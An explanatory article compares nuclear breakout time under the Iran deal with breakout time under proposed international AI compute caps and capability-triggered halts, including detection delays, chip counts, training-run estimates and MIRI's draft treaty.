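# Breakout time under AI compute caps and capability-triggered halts

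## Breakout time in nuclear agreements and in limits on AI

In nuclear arms control, breakout time is how long a country would need, once it decided to build a bomb, to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for the first one. The term became widely known through the talks over Iran's nuclear programme, in which American negotiators sought a deal that would keep the country's breakout time at a year or more. People who want international limits on AI have since borrowed the idea to ask how long a government that broke a proposed limit would need to reach the forbidden kind of AI, and whether other governments could find out and act before then.

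Nuclear breakout time covers only the time needed to produce the material. Natural uranium is less than 1% U-235, the isotope that fuels a nuclear explosion. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas. Most power plants run on uranium with 3 to 5% U-235, and weapons-grade uranium has about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce either, as a former US nuclear official explains in Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020).

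A country with enough weapons-grade uranium gas must still turn it into metal, machine the metal into parts, and fit those into a device with working explosives and firing circuits. When the talks with Iran concluded in 2015, US intelligence agencies estimated that this work would take about a year, according to *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing paper. They assumed that Iran could do it while still enriching uranium, so the whole bomb would also have taken about a year. Later estimates vary widely. *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, a May 2026 explainer by the physicist John Holdren, puts the respectable ones at between a month and a year after the country has the material. Negotiators concentrated on the uranium because producing it was the longest part of the job. Producing it also takes large plants, whereas a country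 can do much of the weapon work out of sight in a small laboratory.

### What the inspectors measure

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, defines a "significant quantity" in its safeguards glossary as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. This is 25 kg of U-235 for highly enriched uranium (20% U-235 or more) and 8 kg for plutonium. These figures are meant as accounting thresholds and allow for losses in manufacture, and a skilled designer could make a bomb with less.

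A related measure, conversion time, is the time a state would need to turn a given material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA's estimates are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that the state already has every facility it needs, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts. On those assumptions, highly enriched uranium would take 7 to 10 days to convert if it is already metal and one to three weeks if it is a pure compound. Uranium containing less than 20% uranium-235 would take three to twelve months.

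The pace of inspection depends on these numbers. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes earlier IAEA guidance that inspectors should be able to detect a diversion in about the time that conversion would take. A stock that could become bomb parts in two weeks therefore needs far closer watching than one that would need most of a year.

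Detecting a violation does not by itself stop it. Jon Wolfsthal, who served on President Obama's National Security Council, wrote in 2022 that the one-year goal for Iran was meant to leave time "to generate an international response", a remark cited in the April 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service paper. Breakout time therefore has to cover two delays. The detection delay runs from the start of a violation to its discovery by others. The implementation delay runs from discovery to the completion of an effective response, such as sanctions, sabotage or an air strike. The response window is the breakout time minus the implementation delay, and inspectors must discover the violation within it. If breakout takes twelve months and an effective response takes eight, inspectors have four months to discover the violation.

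### The enrichment arithmetic

Much of the work of making bomb fuel is done at low enrichment levels. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's graphic *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019) illustrates this by counting atoms. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are U-235. A plant has to remove 860 of the other 993 to reach 5% U-235, another 105 to reach 20%, and only 27 more to reach roughly 90%.

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* gives figures for the work needed to make one kilogram of 90% uranium from various starting materials, taken from a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin. The table below uses these figures and adds a row for 60% uranium, calculated with the same standard formula. The last column converts the work into time, assuming one significant quantity (about 28 kg of 90% uranium) and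 5,060 of Iran's oldest centrifuges, the IR-1, each delivering 0.8 SWU a year. That was their average output before 2016, according to *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025).

| Starting material | Uranium needed per kg of 90% product | Work still to do per kg | Share of work already done | Time to one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.711%) | 288 kg | 170.4 SWU | none | 14 months |
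| 3.67% | 27 kg | 63.3 SWU | 63% | 5 months |
| 19.75% | 4.6 kg | 17.7 SWU | 90% | 6 weeks |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 4.4 SWU | 97% | 11 days |

Each row after the first assumes that the country already holds enough of the starting material. Even a legal stock can therefore be a problem. Uranium at 3.67% is ordinary reactor fuel, and a government can have good civilian reasons for holding it, but nearly two thirds of the enrichment work needed for a bomb has already been done. At 60%, almost none of the work remains, because so little material is left to process.

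The exact shares depend on the assumptions. Holdren also gets 97% for uranium at 60%, aiming for a slightly purer product. Goldston (2026) gets 99% in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, mainly because the two calculations leave different amounts of U-235 in the waste. A state in a hurry can leave more behind if it has plenty of enriched feed. Goldston calculates that a single group of 175 IR-6 centrifuges, one of Iran's better models, could turn 60% uranium into enough material for one bomb every 25 days.

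The end point of a breakout calculation is partly a convention, even for a substance as well understood as uranium. Holdren notes that a bomb can use 60% uranium without further enrichment to 90%, though the explosion would be weaker or the weapon much heavier.

The published breakout figure for Iran assumed a dash at declared sites, where inspectors would probably see it begin. It did not cover hidden plants, although the same arithmetic applies to them. The Congressional Research Service reports that the US government long judged Iran more likely to use a secret plant, though neither Washington nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence of secret production of bomb material. Lincy and Milhollin observe that no country has ever diverted inspected material and raced to build a bomb with it. They think this is plainly because a country that did this would risk discovery before it succeeded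 and would invite an attack on the sites it was using.

A secret route to a bomb can be much faster if it starts from a diverted stock of enriched uranium. Iran Watch, which publishes Lincy and Milhollin's timetable, modelled a hidden plant making fuel for five bombs with 3,132 centrifuges, which would fit in the space of two hockey rinks. The work would take 496 days from natural uranium, 153 days from uranium enriched to 5%, and 15 days from uranium enriched to 60%. These figures exclude the time to build the plant, and construction may offer the best chance of detecting it. Once the centrifuges are running, a government with 60% uranium could finish before anyone found the plant.

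### The 2015 deal and what became of it

The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (JCPOA) is the agreement Iran reached in Vienna in 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. At the start of the talks, Iran's breakout time was two to three months. According to Defense One, the American negotiators were told to extend it to a year and keep it there for a decade or more.

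The same account describes the variables as sliders. More uranium, higher enrichment and more or better centrifuges all shorten breakout time, so negotiators can allow more of one in exchange for less of another. The JCPOA lowered all of them. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, and the deal let it enrich with only 5,060, all IR-1s. Iran had also stockpiled about 12,000 kg of uranium, some of it enriched to nearly 20%, and the deal let it keep only 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas enriched to no more than 3.67%. The deal also restricted work on advanced centrifuges and required Iran to redesign an unfinished reactor that would have produced plutonium well suited to weapons.

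A rough calculation shows how these limits give a breakout time of about a year. The permitted 300 kg is about a quarter of what one bomb requires, according to the Arms Control Association's *Section 3: Understanding the JCPOA*. Iran would have had to make the other three quarters from natural uranium, which takes about 3,900 SWU on the table's figures. Since 5,060 IR-1s produce about 4,050 SWU a year, this would have taken a little under twelve months, not counting breakdowns or time spent rearranging the machines.

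Neither limit would have been enough alone. Breakout would have taken about five months with the same machines and an unlimited stock of uranium enriched to 3.67%, and about three months with the stock held at 300 kg and all 19,000 centrifuges running at IR-1 speed.

The one-year breakout time was not meant to be permanent. In its April 2015 summary of the framework, the White House promised it for at least ten years, and the limits behind it were due to start expiring in January 2026. The estimate was also a selling point for the deal. A State Department official later called it a useful metric for the negotiations and, in the April 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service paper, "an important political yardstick" for judging the deal.

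President Trump took the United States out of the nuclear agreement in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits on its uranium stock and enrichment level in July 2019, and in January 2020 it announced that it would no longer observe any cap on centrifuges. Estimates of breakout time then fell. *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (Albright and Burkhard, 2020) put it at 3.8 months in late February 2020, within a range of 3.1 to 4.6. Iran started enriching to 60% in April 2021. By March 2022 a State Department official said breakout could take as little as one week, and in May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "probably less than one week".

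Over the same years, Iran is not known to have made a bomb, and a public US assessment in 2025 judged that it was not building one. Breakout time measures how close a state is to having the material for a bomb, not whether its leaders intend to build one. A short breakout time is dangerous mainly because it leaves others little time to find out what those leaders intend.

Part of the loss of breakout time was probably irreversible. According to the Congressional Research Service, State Department officials judged that if Iran had gone back to its JCPOA obligations, its breakout time would have lengthened but stayed below a year. Iran could have shipped out its uranium and put its new centrifuges into storage, but it would have kept the experience of running them.

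Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 and attacked the country again from February 2026. By October 2026 the Congressional Research Service described the JCPOA as effectively no longer in force. The IAEA estimates that Iran still has 440.9 kg of uranium gas enriched to up to 60% and another 184.1 kg enriched to up to 20%. Iran's foreign minister has said that the enriched uranium is under the rubble. Officials of both governments say that Iran has not resumed enrichment. Iran and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding in June 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Country Resources* page records that their 60-day window for reaching a nuclear deal closed in August. By November they were still arguing about how to begin talks.

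Nobody outside Iran can check much of this. On 13 November, Stephanie Liechtenstein (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, that the IAEA had been unable to verify the stockpile since the June 2025 bombing. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power reactor in September 2026, but they have never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran first told them about just before the 2025 strikes. Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the United States threatens to attack. A week later, the American, British, French and German governments accused Tehran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy (2026) in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

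Holdren says it is impossible to say how long Iran would now need to produce uranium suitable for a weapon. The method of calculation hasn't changed, but it depends on how much usable uranium and how many working centrifuges Iran has, and there are no reliable figures for either without inspectors.

### Two ways of limiting AI

In AI, breakout time is how long a state would need, once it decides to break out, to reach a forbidden capability from what an agreement lets it keep. That may include chips, existing AI models and the staff who know how to improve them. Some proposals copy the JCPOA's design outright, but most of the debate concerns two broader kinds of agreement, compute caps and capability-triggered halts.

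A compute-keyed ban forbids or caps AI development based on how much computing power ("compute") someone holds or uses, regardless of what the resulting model can do. It might limit how many advanced chips a company or state may own, or how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) may go into training a model. Inspectors would look for hardware and electricity use and would not need to judge how capable a model is.

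A capability-triggered halt permits development until a model shows, or is expected to show, a dangerous capability from an agreed list, and then stops it. The list might include giving serious help with a biological weapon, or doing AI research without human researchers. The test result or other condition that sets off the halt is called the trigger. Until then, developers may build larger models and buy more chips, so when the halt begins they may already have models close to a forbidden capability and a great deal of computing power. This could be like measuring Iran's breakout time from a point when it already has 60% enriched uranium and all its centrifuges are still installed.

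Advanced chips are comparable to enriched uranium because large AI projects cannot do without them and because their supply chain includes so few companies that governments could hope to monitor it. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The comparison is limited, however, because a kilogram of enriched uranium does not help enrich the next kilogram, whereas AI models already help researchers build better models, and each advance can shorten the time to the next.

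## What sets the breakout time of an AI programme

An AI agreement, like a nuclear one, can stop a violator only if the detection delay and the implementation delay together are shorter than the breakout time.

The condition also applies where governments rely on threats instead of a treaty. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider a world in which great powers hold back one another's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. They argue that each power would have to detect and disrupt a dangerous project before it could give its owner a decisive advantage.

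Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, writes the condition as an inequality for a pause between a leading country and a follower. D is the detection delay, ℓ is the implementation delay, and T is the time the follower would need, if it cheated, to catch up with the paused leader. The leader can respond in time if

D + ℓ < T

In this model, the leader responds by resuming its own development, which may be quicker than forcing a rival to stop. The leader also keeps its lead if the pause is due to end before T has passed, because it would then restart on schedule even if it had discovered nothing.

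### What a state would start with

A state that already has a good model has less left to do to break out, and even a strict compute cap may leave it with one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a global halt to the most advanced AI development. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, but by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than that, and anyone can download many of them. The draft therefore lets people keep using the older models and bans only further training on them above 10²³ FLOP. A violator could start from the best of these models, which might be well ahead of anything it could legally train from scratch.

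More chips shorten the final training run. They also speed up the research that comes before it, because researchers need chips to test ideas. Training time falls roughly in proportion to the number of chips, but research speeds up by less. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of research. Even so, in the model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a paused leader with its own smaller stock of chips, but only 4.4 months with as much computing power as the leader.

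With very few chips, the wait could be much longer. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a government hiding 1.5% of its computing power from inspectors would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve their successors at a rapidly increasing pace. The decade is a forecast, and Gan's numbers are illustrative settings rather than measurements, some of them taken from the AI Futures Project's own scenarios.

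A state with no data centre for its chips must build one first. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a one-gigawatt site would take twelve.

The algorithms a country knows affect its breakout time because a better training method reaches the same result with fewer operations. Methods also spread between countries. In Gan's model, about four fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from knowledge developed by the leader. This contribution shrinks as the follower approaches a leader that has stopped, so a country six months behind needs twelve months to catch up. An agreement cannot remove knowledge a country already has, just as the JCPOA could not erase Iran's experience with advanced centrifuges.

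Breakout time also depends on how quickly a state can assemble people who can apply the methods. Scher and colleagues think that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. A state that had kept its best researchers together on permitted work could start at once. If they had moved to other fields, the state would have to bring them back first, which other governments might notice.

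The hardest factor to measure is how much existing AI speeds up research. Gan models progress from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The model assumes that research with the same chips is ten times as fast at the end of this progression as at the start, and that the supply of chips doubles every six months. On these assumptions, a leading project at full speed takes 18 months to complete the progression, with about 15 of those months spent getting halfway. A leader that stopped at the midpoint would therefore have a breakout time of about three months.

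### Where the violation begins

Breakout time starts at different points under the two kinds of agreement. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. A violation could therefore begin when someone connects a seventeenth H100 in an undeclared building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval in advance, and larger runs are illegal. The draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what the chips were for.

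A violator at that point must still gather far more chips without attracting attention, find power and cooling for them, run experiments, and then train a model. Other governments can discover the project at any of these stages.

A capability-triggered halt leaves almost all of this preparation legal. Before the trigger, a company can fill a data centre with a million chips, train a model that falls just short of the forbidden capability, and write and test the code for the next one. Inspectors could watch every step without finding a violation. If the government then decides to ignore the halt, the violation begins with the next training run, or perhaps with a little more training on the existing model. Inspectors in the building might discover this within hours, but hours may be a large part of the time available to respond.

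The trigger can also come too late. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. If a developer finds the forbidden capability only after training a model, the developer's government has the capability before any violation has begun, and the breakout time is zero. An agreement can reduce this risk by setting the trigger at an earlier warning sign, but someone must then judge how far that sign is from the forbidden capability.

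A compute cap has a similar weakness if it limits training but leaves the chips in place. The draft treaty would allow existing data centres to keep running older models under inspection. A government that expelled the inspectors could use all of its data centres immediately, so an open breach could be much faster than a secret one. The draft acknowledges this, and estimates that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the existing chips and the industry that makes them. It takes the more permissive approach to keep today's AI usable, and relies on inspection and a willingness to enforce the treaty to make up for the shorter breakout time.

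### How long the final training run takes

A simple calculation shows the effect of chips. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, the length of a run in seconds is the total FLOP divided by the product of the number of chips and 4 × 10¹⁴. That rate is about 40% of the peak speed that the draft treaty lists for the chip. The 40% is an assumption, since large runs vary in how much of the peak they achieve.

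| H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1 million | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 10 million | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 2.9 days |

A violator would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit with sixteen chips, the largest group that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. Scher and colleagues estimate two years for the same run because they assume that the chips use faster, less precise arithmetic and achieve 50% of their peak speed. Either way, so few chips would be of little use for quickly training a far larger model.

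Suppose the forbidden capability takes a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the treaty's limit. (This figure is illustrative, not a known danger level.) A state with 100,000 chips would need about 290 days. If other governments took six months to complete a response, they would have a little under four months to discover the run. A state with ten million chips would finish in under three days, which is too short for sanctions or negotiations to work.

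*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so a state with ten million would hold about half of them. The state would probably also need to spread one run across many sites without losing efficiency, and it is generous to assume it could. But a capability-triggered halt doesn't limit how many chips a country may own, and the number of chips would keep rising until the trigger was met.

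The table covers only the final run. Before it, researchers have to prepare data, try out methods on smaller models and fix whatever fails when they scale up. Afterwards they usually train the model further to make it useful. For a state with ten million chips, this other work could easily take longer than the final run. The real gap between large and small stocks is therefore narrower than in the table. On Gan's assumption about research, a hundred times as many chips would speed up the final run a hundredfold but the experiments only tenfold.

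Building a data centre can add more to breakout time than the training run. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, so a gigawatt site would hold about a million. Such a site would complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in 29 days, but building it might take a year. Construction adds much to the breakout time of a state that has to build in secret, but nothing if the state was allowed to build before the halt.

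Other developments could make the last step shorter than any run of 10²⁷ FLOP. If further training on an existing model were enough, 100,000 chips could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²³ FLOP for such training in 42 minutes. Scher and colleagues also note that developers have begun to get better results by letting models compute for longer on each question. A dangerous capability might then depend less on the size of the training run, and a calculation based on that run would overestimate the breakout time.

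### Why nobody can fix the finish line

Inspectors can calculate a breakout time for uranium because the IAEA's figure of 25 kg of uranium-235, though partly a convention, rests on well-understood physics. AI has no similar figure. The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, and no formula converts it into a number of operations. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows what scale of training would produce especially dangerous abilities. Koopmanschap and Barten build their analysis around the possibility that dangerous capabilities will need less computing power over time.

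This uncertainty carries over into the estimates. In the row for 100,000 chips, the final run takes 290 days if the danger threshold is 10²⁷ FLOP, 29 days if it is 10²⁶ and less than three if it is 10²⁵. Albright and Burkhard's 2020 estimate for Iran spanned only about six weeks. A government might be able to plan around an error of that size, but an error of a factor of ten or a hundred could leave it no time to respond.

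Governments would also have to agree on which dangers they want to prevent. A model that gives serious help with a biological weapon might appear long before superintelligence, and a model that automates AI research might be the point of no return if later progress is too fast to stop. Barnett and Scher list where such points lie as one of their open research questions.

Whether a breakout succeeds can depend on whether the endpoint is a temporary lead or a final milestone. In one version of Gan's example, the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader never responds. The follower overtakes the paused leader after 12 months, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The breakout time is therefore 12 months if a temporary lead is enough to do serious harm, but the breakout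 fails if only the final milestone matters.

Because of this uncertainty, Scher and colleagues prefer to set the limit low. Their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025. They expect models under the limit to be safe with the algorithms of that time, and want some margin in case the algorithms improve. But a limit set too low also blocks useful models that would have done no harm.

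Comparisons of breakout time between agreements are more reliable than estimates of the breakout times themselves. Other things being equal, a state with a hundred times as many chips will reach a dangerous level of capability sooner, wherever that level lies, and so will a state that starts from a better model. Negotiators can use this to see which of two proposals leaves more time. They cannot yet promise a year's warning, as the White House did for Iran, because that would require knowing what level of capability is dangerous.

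## The case for capping compute well below the danger level

If nobody knows how much computing power it takes to train a dangerous model, governments could agree to cap training far below any amount that might be enough. Miotti (2023) drafted a treaty to do this in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. The treaty would have banned AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and regulated those above 10²¹, using computing power as a proxy for capability. Miotti expected the limits to fall as training methods improved, so governments would have met in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban.

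The ban covered owning and using such systems as well as building them, so it would have outlawed products already on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-4. In its *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later described GPT-4 as the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

That draft, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, is now the most detailed case for a low cap. It keeps the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, even though Miotti had expected the number to fall. It also specifies much of what Miotti left to later negotiations, such as how inspectors would find the chips and how other governments could respond to cheating.

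### What the MIRI draft would require

Developers could train freely below 10²² FLOP, which sixteen H100s could perform in about a week. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to submit their code, open their data to supervised inspection and use only methods from an approved list. US and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treated 30 days without a reply from the inspecting agency as approval.

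In a post explaining the thresholds, MIRI says a training run at the upper limit would cost around a million dollars. A commenter on the post noted that the limit is far below the thresholds in existing law. The European Union's AI Act sets its "systemic risk" threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶. Neither law bans models above its threshold.

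Governments would have 120 days to find every group of chips with more computing power than sixteen H100s and bring it into a declared site. Inspectors would aim to monitor every cluster of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Scher and colleagues think the smallest clusters could take two years, despite the 120-day deadline. Big data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a shared site and use them remotely.

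The figure of sixteen is a guess, as the authors acknowledge. In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher set the threshold at about eight H100s, and the published draft says governments might have to return to eight.

The draft also restricts research into more efficient ways to train general-purpose models, methods for spreading a training run over many sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. An international office would decide which of this research scientists could do under supervision and which would be banned. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Scher calls checking compliance with the research ban one of the plan's "big question marks".

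MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt all this at once. In the path it sketches, the United States and China first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and begin tracking chips at home. They then open secure lines between officials, tell each other about their largest training runs and test inspection methods together. Binding limits come after these steps.

This gradual approach is politically easier, but it is hard to reconcile with the case for stopping early, because companies could keep training larger models throughout the first two stages. Scher also worries that a government expecting inspectors in a year might use that year to set up a secret data centre.

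### Why such a low limit

The argument starts from the difficulty of predicting what a model trained with a given amount of compute will be able to do. Developers have "scaling laws", formulas fitted to small training runs that forecast how well a larger model will predict text. But nobody has a reliable way to tell from that score whether the model could, say, run an AI research project by itself. The formulas also assume that the algorithms and the quality of the data stay the same, and both have been improving quickly. MIRI concludes that scaling laws cannot show how many operations would produce superintelligence or an automated AI researcher.

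If governments set the compute limit too low, people lose useful AI for a while and the limit can be raised later, but if they set it too high, someone may train a model that nobody can contain. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where braking is sensible.

Even if a dangerous model stayed under its owner's control, it would make the agreement harder to enforce. Inspectors can concentrate on large training runs as long as no existing model is dangerous to use. Once a dangerous model exists, they also have to check how people use it, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much more difficult and intrusive. A model that could do AI research would be especially troublesome because its owner could use it to find methods that need fewer chips.

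In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously good enough at AI research for this to matter much. That judgement now looks out of date. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that GPT-6 is already capable enough to speed up AI research to a worrying degree. If so, a cap on new training would come too late to avoid the harder kind of inspection, because inspectors would have to watch how people use some existing models from the start.

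The case for measuring computing power is that inspectors can count chips. A chip has a location and needs electricity, and nearly all the important ones pass through a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three firms dominate the fast memory that the chips need. Scher guesses that about three factories produce all the main processors, so inspectors could record everything that leaves them. Inspectors have no comparable way to count capabilities. Testers may miss an ability because they asked the wrong questions, and they can test a model only after it has been trained.

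Counting the chips that already exist is harder. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. With a range that wide, the first inventory could be wrong by hundreds of thousands of chips.

If the chip count were accurate, cheating would take a long time. Sixteen chips would be far too few, so a serious violator would have to obtain thousands more, and someone could notice each purchase or diversion. The draft would also let the United States and China, which would jointly govern the agreement, limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that stockpiles do not shorten breakout times.

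The argument for caution is persuasive, but it does not justify a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in particular, since the same reasoning could support 10²³ or 10²⁰. Another commenter on MIRI's post thought that 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for superintelligence with the right methods. One H100 could perform that much computation in little more than a day, and no inspectorate could prevent that.

MIRI accepts that its compute limit is "a gamble". It is betting that nobody could train superintelligence with 10²⁴ FLOP using the methods known when the agreement starts. It is also betting that nobody could do so with 10²² FLOP, the most that developers could use without supervision, even after some illegal research. The limit is a compromise between safety, the value of the AI that people would give up, and what inspectors could enforce.

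### How much time the margin would buy

Scher and colleagues do not say how much breakout time their cap should guarantee. Their estimate of a decade or more applies only if governments also dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them. They are not convinced that the extra time would be worth losing all the useful work the chips could do.

The safety margin in the draft is therefore a quantity of computation, and converting it into time requires assuming where the danger starts and how many chips the violator has. The draft estimates that 1,000 hidden H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. The same chips would need about four months if a model became dangerous at ten times that amount, and a little over three years if it became dangerous at a hundred times. With 10,000 chips, even the hundredfold margin would last only about four months, not counting the work before and after the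 final run.

The training limit does little by itself to slow a violator, who will ignore it. It helps mainly by holding back the models and experience a violator could start from. Most of the delay comes from a shortage of chips, which a government would not face if it seized its own monitored data centres.

*AI breakout time* proposes that governments first choose a breakout time of at least two to three years, then decide which models and how many chips they can allow. As in the Iran deal, they could trade one limit against the other. Allowing GPT-6 with a certain number of chips might leave about as much time as allowing an older model, Fable 5.0, with twice as many.

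The two to three years include a large margin for error because the aim is to be confident of at least one year, which the post considers enough for slow-moving institutions to respond. If the estimate is three times too long, a plan for three years still leaves one year, while a plan for one year leaves only four months. To get two to three years, the post suggests destroying the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

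A target in years would be more useful to negotiators than a margin in FLOP, because they could compare it with how long detection and a response would take. But *AI breakout time* doesn't calculate which models and chip limits would produce two or three years, and it describes the choice of models to destroy as a gut instinct. Nobody yet knows how to turn its target into a limit. Inspectors could enforce the limit in MIRI's draft even without knowing how much breakout time it would provide.

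### What the authors concede

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would deprive people of the benefits of more capable AI, perhaps for decades. Governments could exempt particular projects, such as medical tools and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, but the exemptions would not cover better general-purpose models, which are mostly what the leading companies sell.

The United States would also give up its lead in AI. Proponents of a low cap think a lead is worth little if it ends in a machine that nobody controls. A government that thinks it could control the machine would see this very differently, and might regard the lead as its main source of bargaining power.

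Inspections could leak secrets. To approve a medium-sized run, foreign inspectors would need to see its code and data, which might include trade secrets or classified material. The draft forbids inspectors to take away data or storage devices and allows less intrusive checks at military and intelligence sites. These limits protect secrets but weaken inspection at some of the sites where a government could most easily cheat.

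AI companies and their investors would lose money as well. Scher compares the plan with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The market for those chemicals was worth around $10 billion, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion when Scher spoke. Comparing the size of a market with the share value of a company exaggerates the difference, but far more money is clearly at stake in AI.

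Governments could also abuse the power to track chips and question researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse in this respect, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of it.

They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these sacrifices, and cite surveys in which many experts put the risk at around that level. Much of the disagreement over the cap is about this estimate. The sacrifices are large and would begin at once, so someone who thinks the danger is remote, or expects to see it coming, has good reason to prefer a later halt.

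### States that stay outside

One objection is that other countries would carry on. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China also stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up.

In a separate post on this objection, MIRI says that the most careful countries would slow down while the least careful kept going, and that one reckless project would be enough to cause a disaster. It adds that researchers might move to countries without restrictions. Companies there could undercut companies that had to follow the rules, and the latter would then lobby their own governments to stay out of the agreement. Members might also send forbidden work abroad. MIRI grants that a pause cannot remove the risk entirely unless it covers the whole world.

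The main reply is that outsiders would have too few chips. Members would refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and would check that nobody was using members' data centres remotely for forbidden training. MIRI thinks that if the members included the United States, China and their close allies, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. The chips outsiders already had would wear out or become obsolete within years. Outsiders could still look for better algorithms, but MIRI expects that a country with little computing power would need many years to make up the difference that way.

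Members would also be forbidden to fund, teach or otherwise help banned research anywhere in the world, and a researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. Countries that joined would get access to shared computing power and help with the cost of inspections. Those that refused could face import bans on their AI services and then sanctions. If one of them came close to building superintelligence, members could sabotage the project, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.

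MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world has treated countries that pursued forbidden weapons, but these examples are not very encouraging. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that heavy sanctions were not enough to stop it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and also have nuclear weapons. People can reasonably call the treaty a success because it kept the number of nuclear states low, but an agreement on superintelligence would fail if a single country built it. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) discusses the shortcomings of the nuclear comparison and instead describes the agreement as a defensive alliance, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

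The reply is much stronger for countries with few chips than for those with many. A small country that stayed out would have to build an entire chip industry or smuggle in thousands of processors, whereas a country that already had large data centres could start at once. MIRI calls it vital that all countries with such data centres join.

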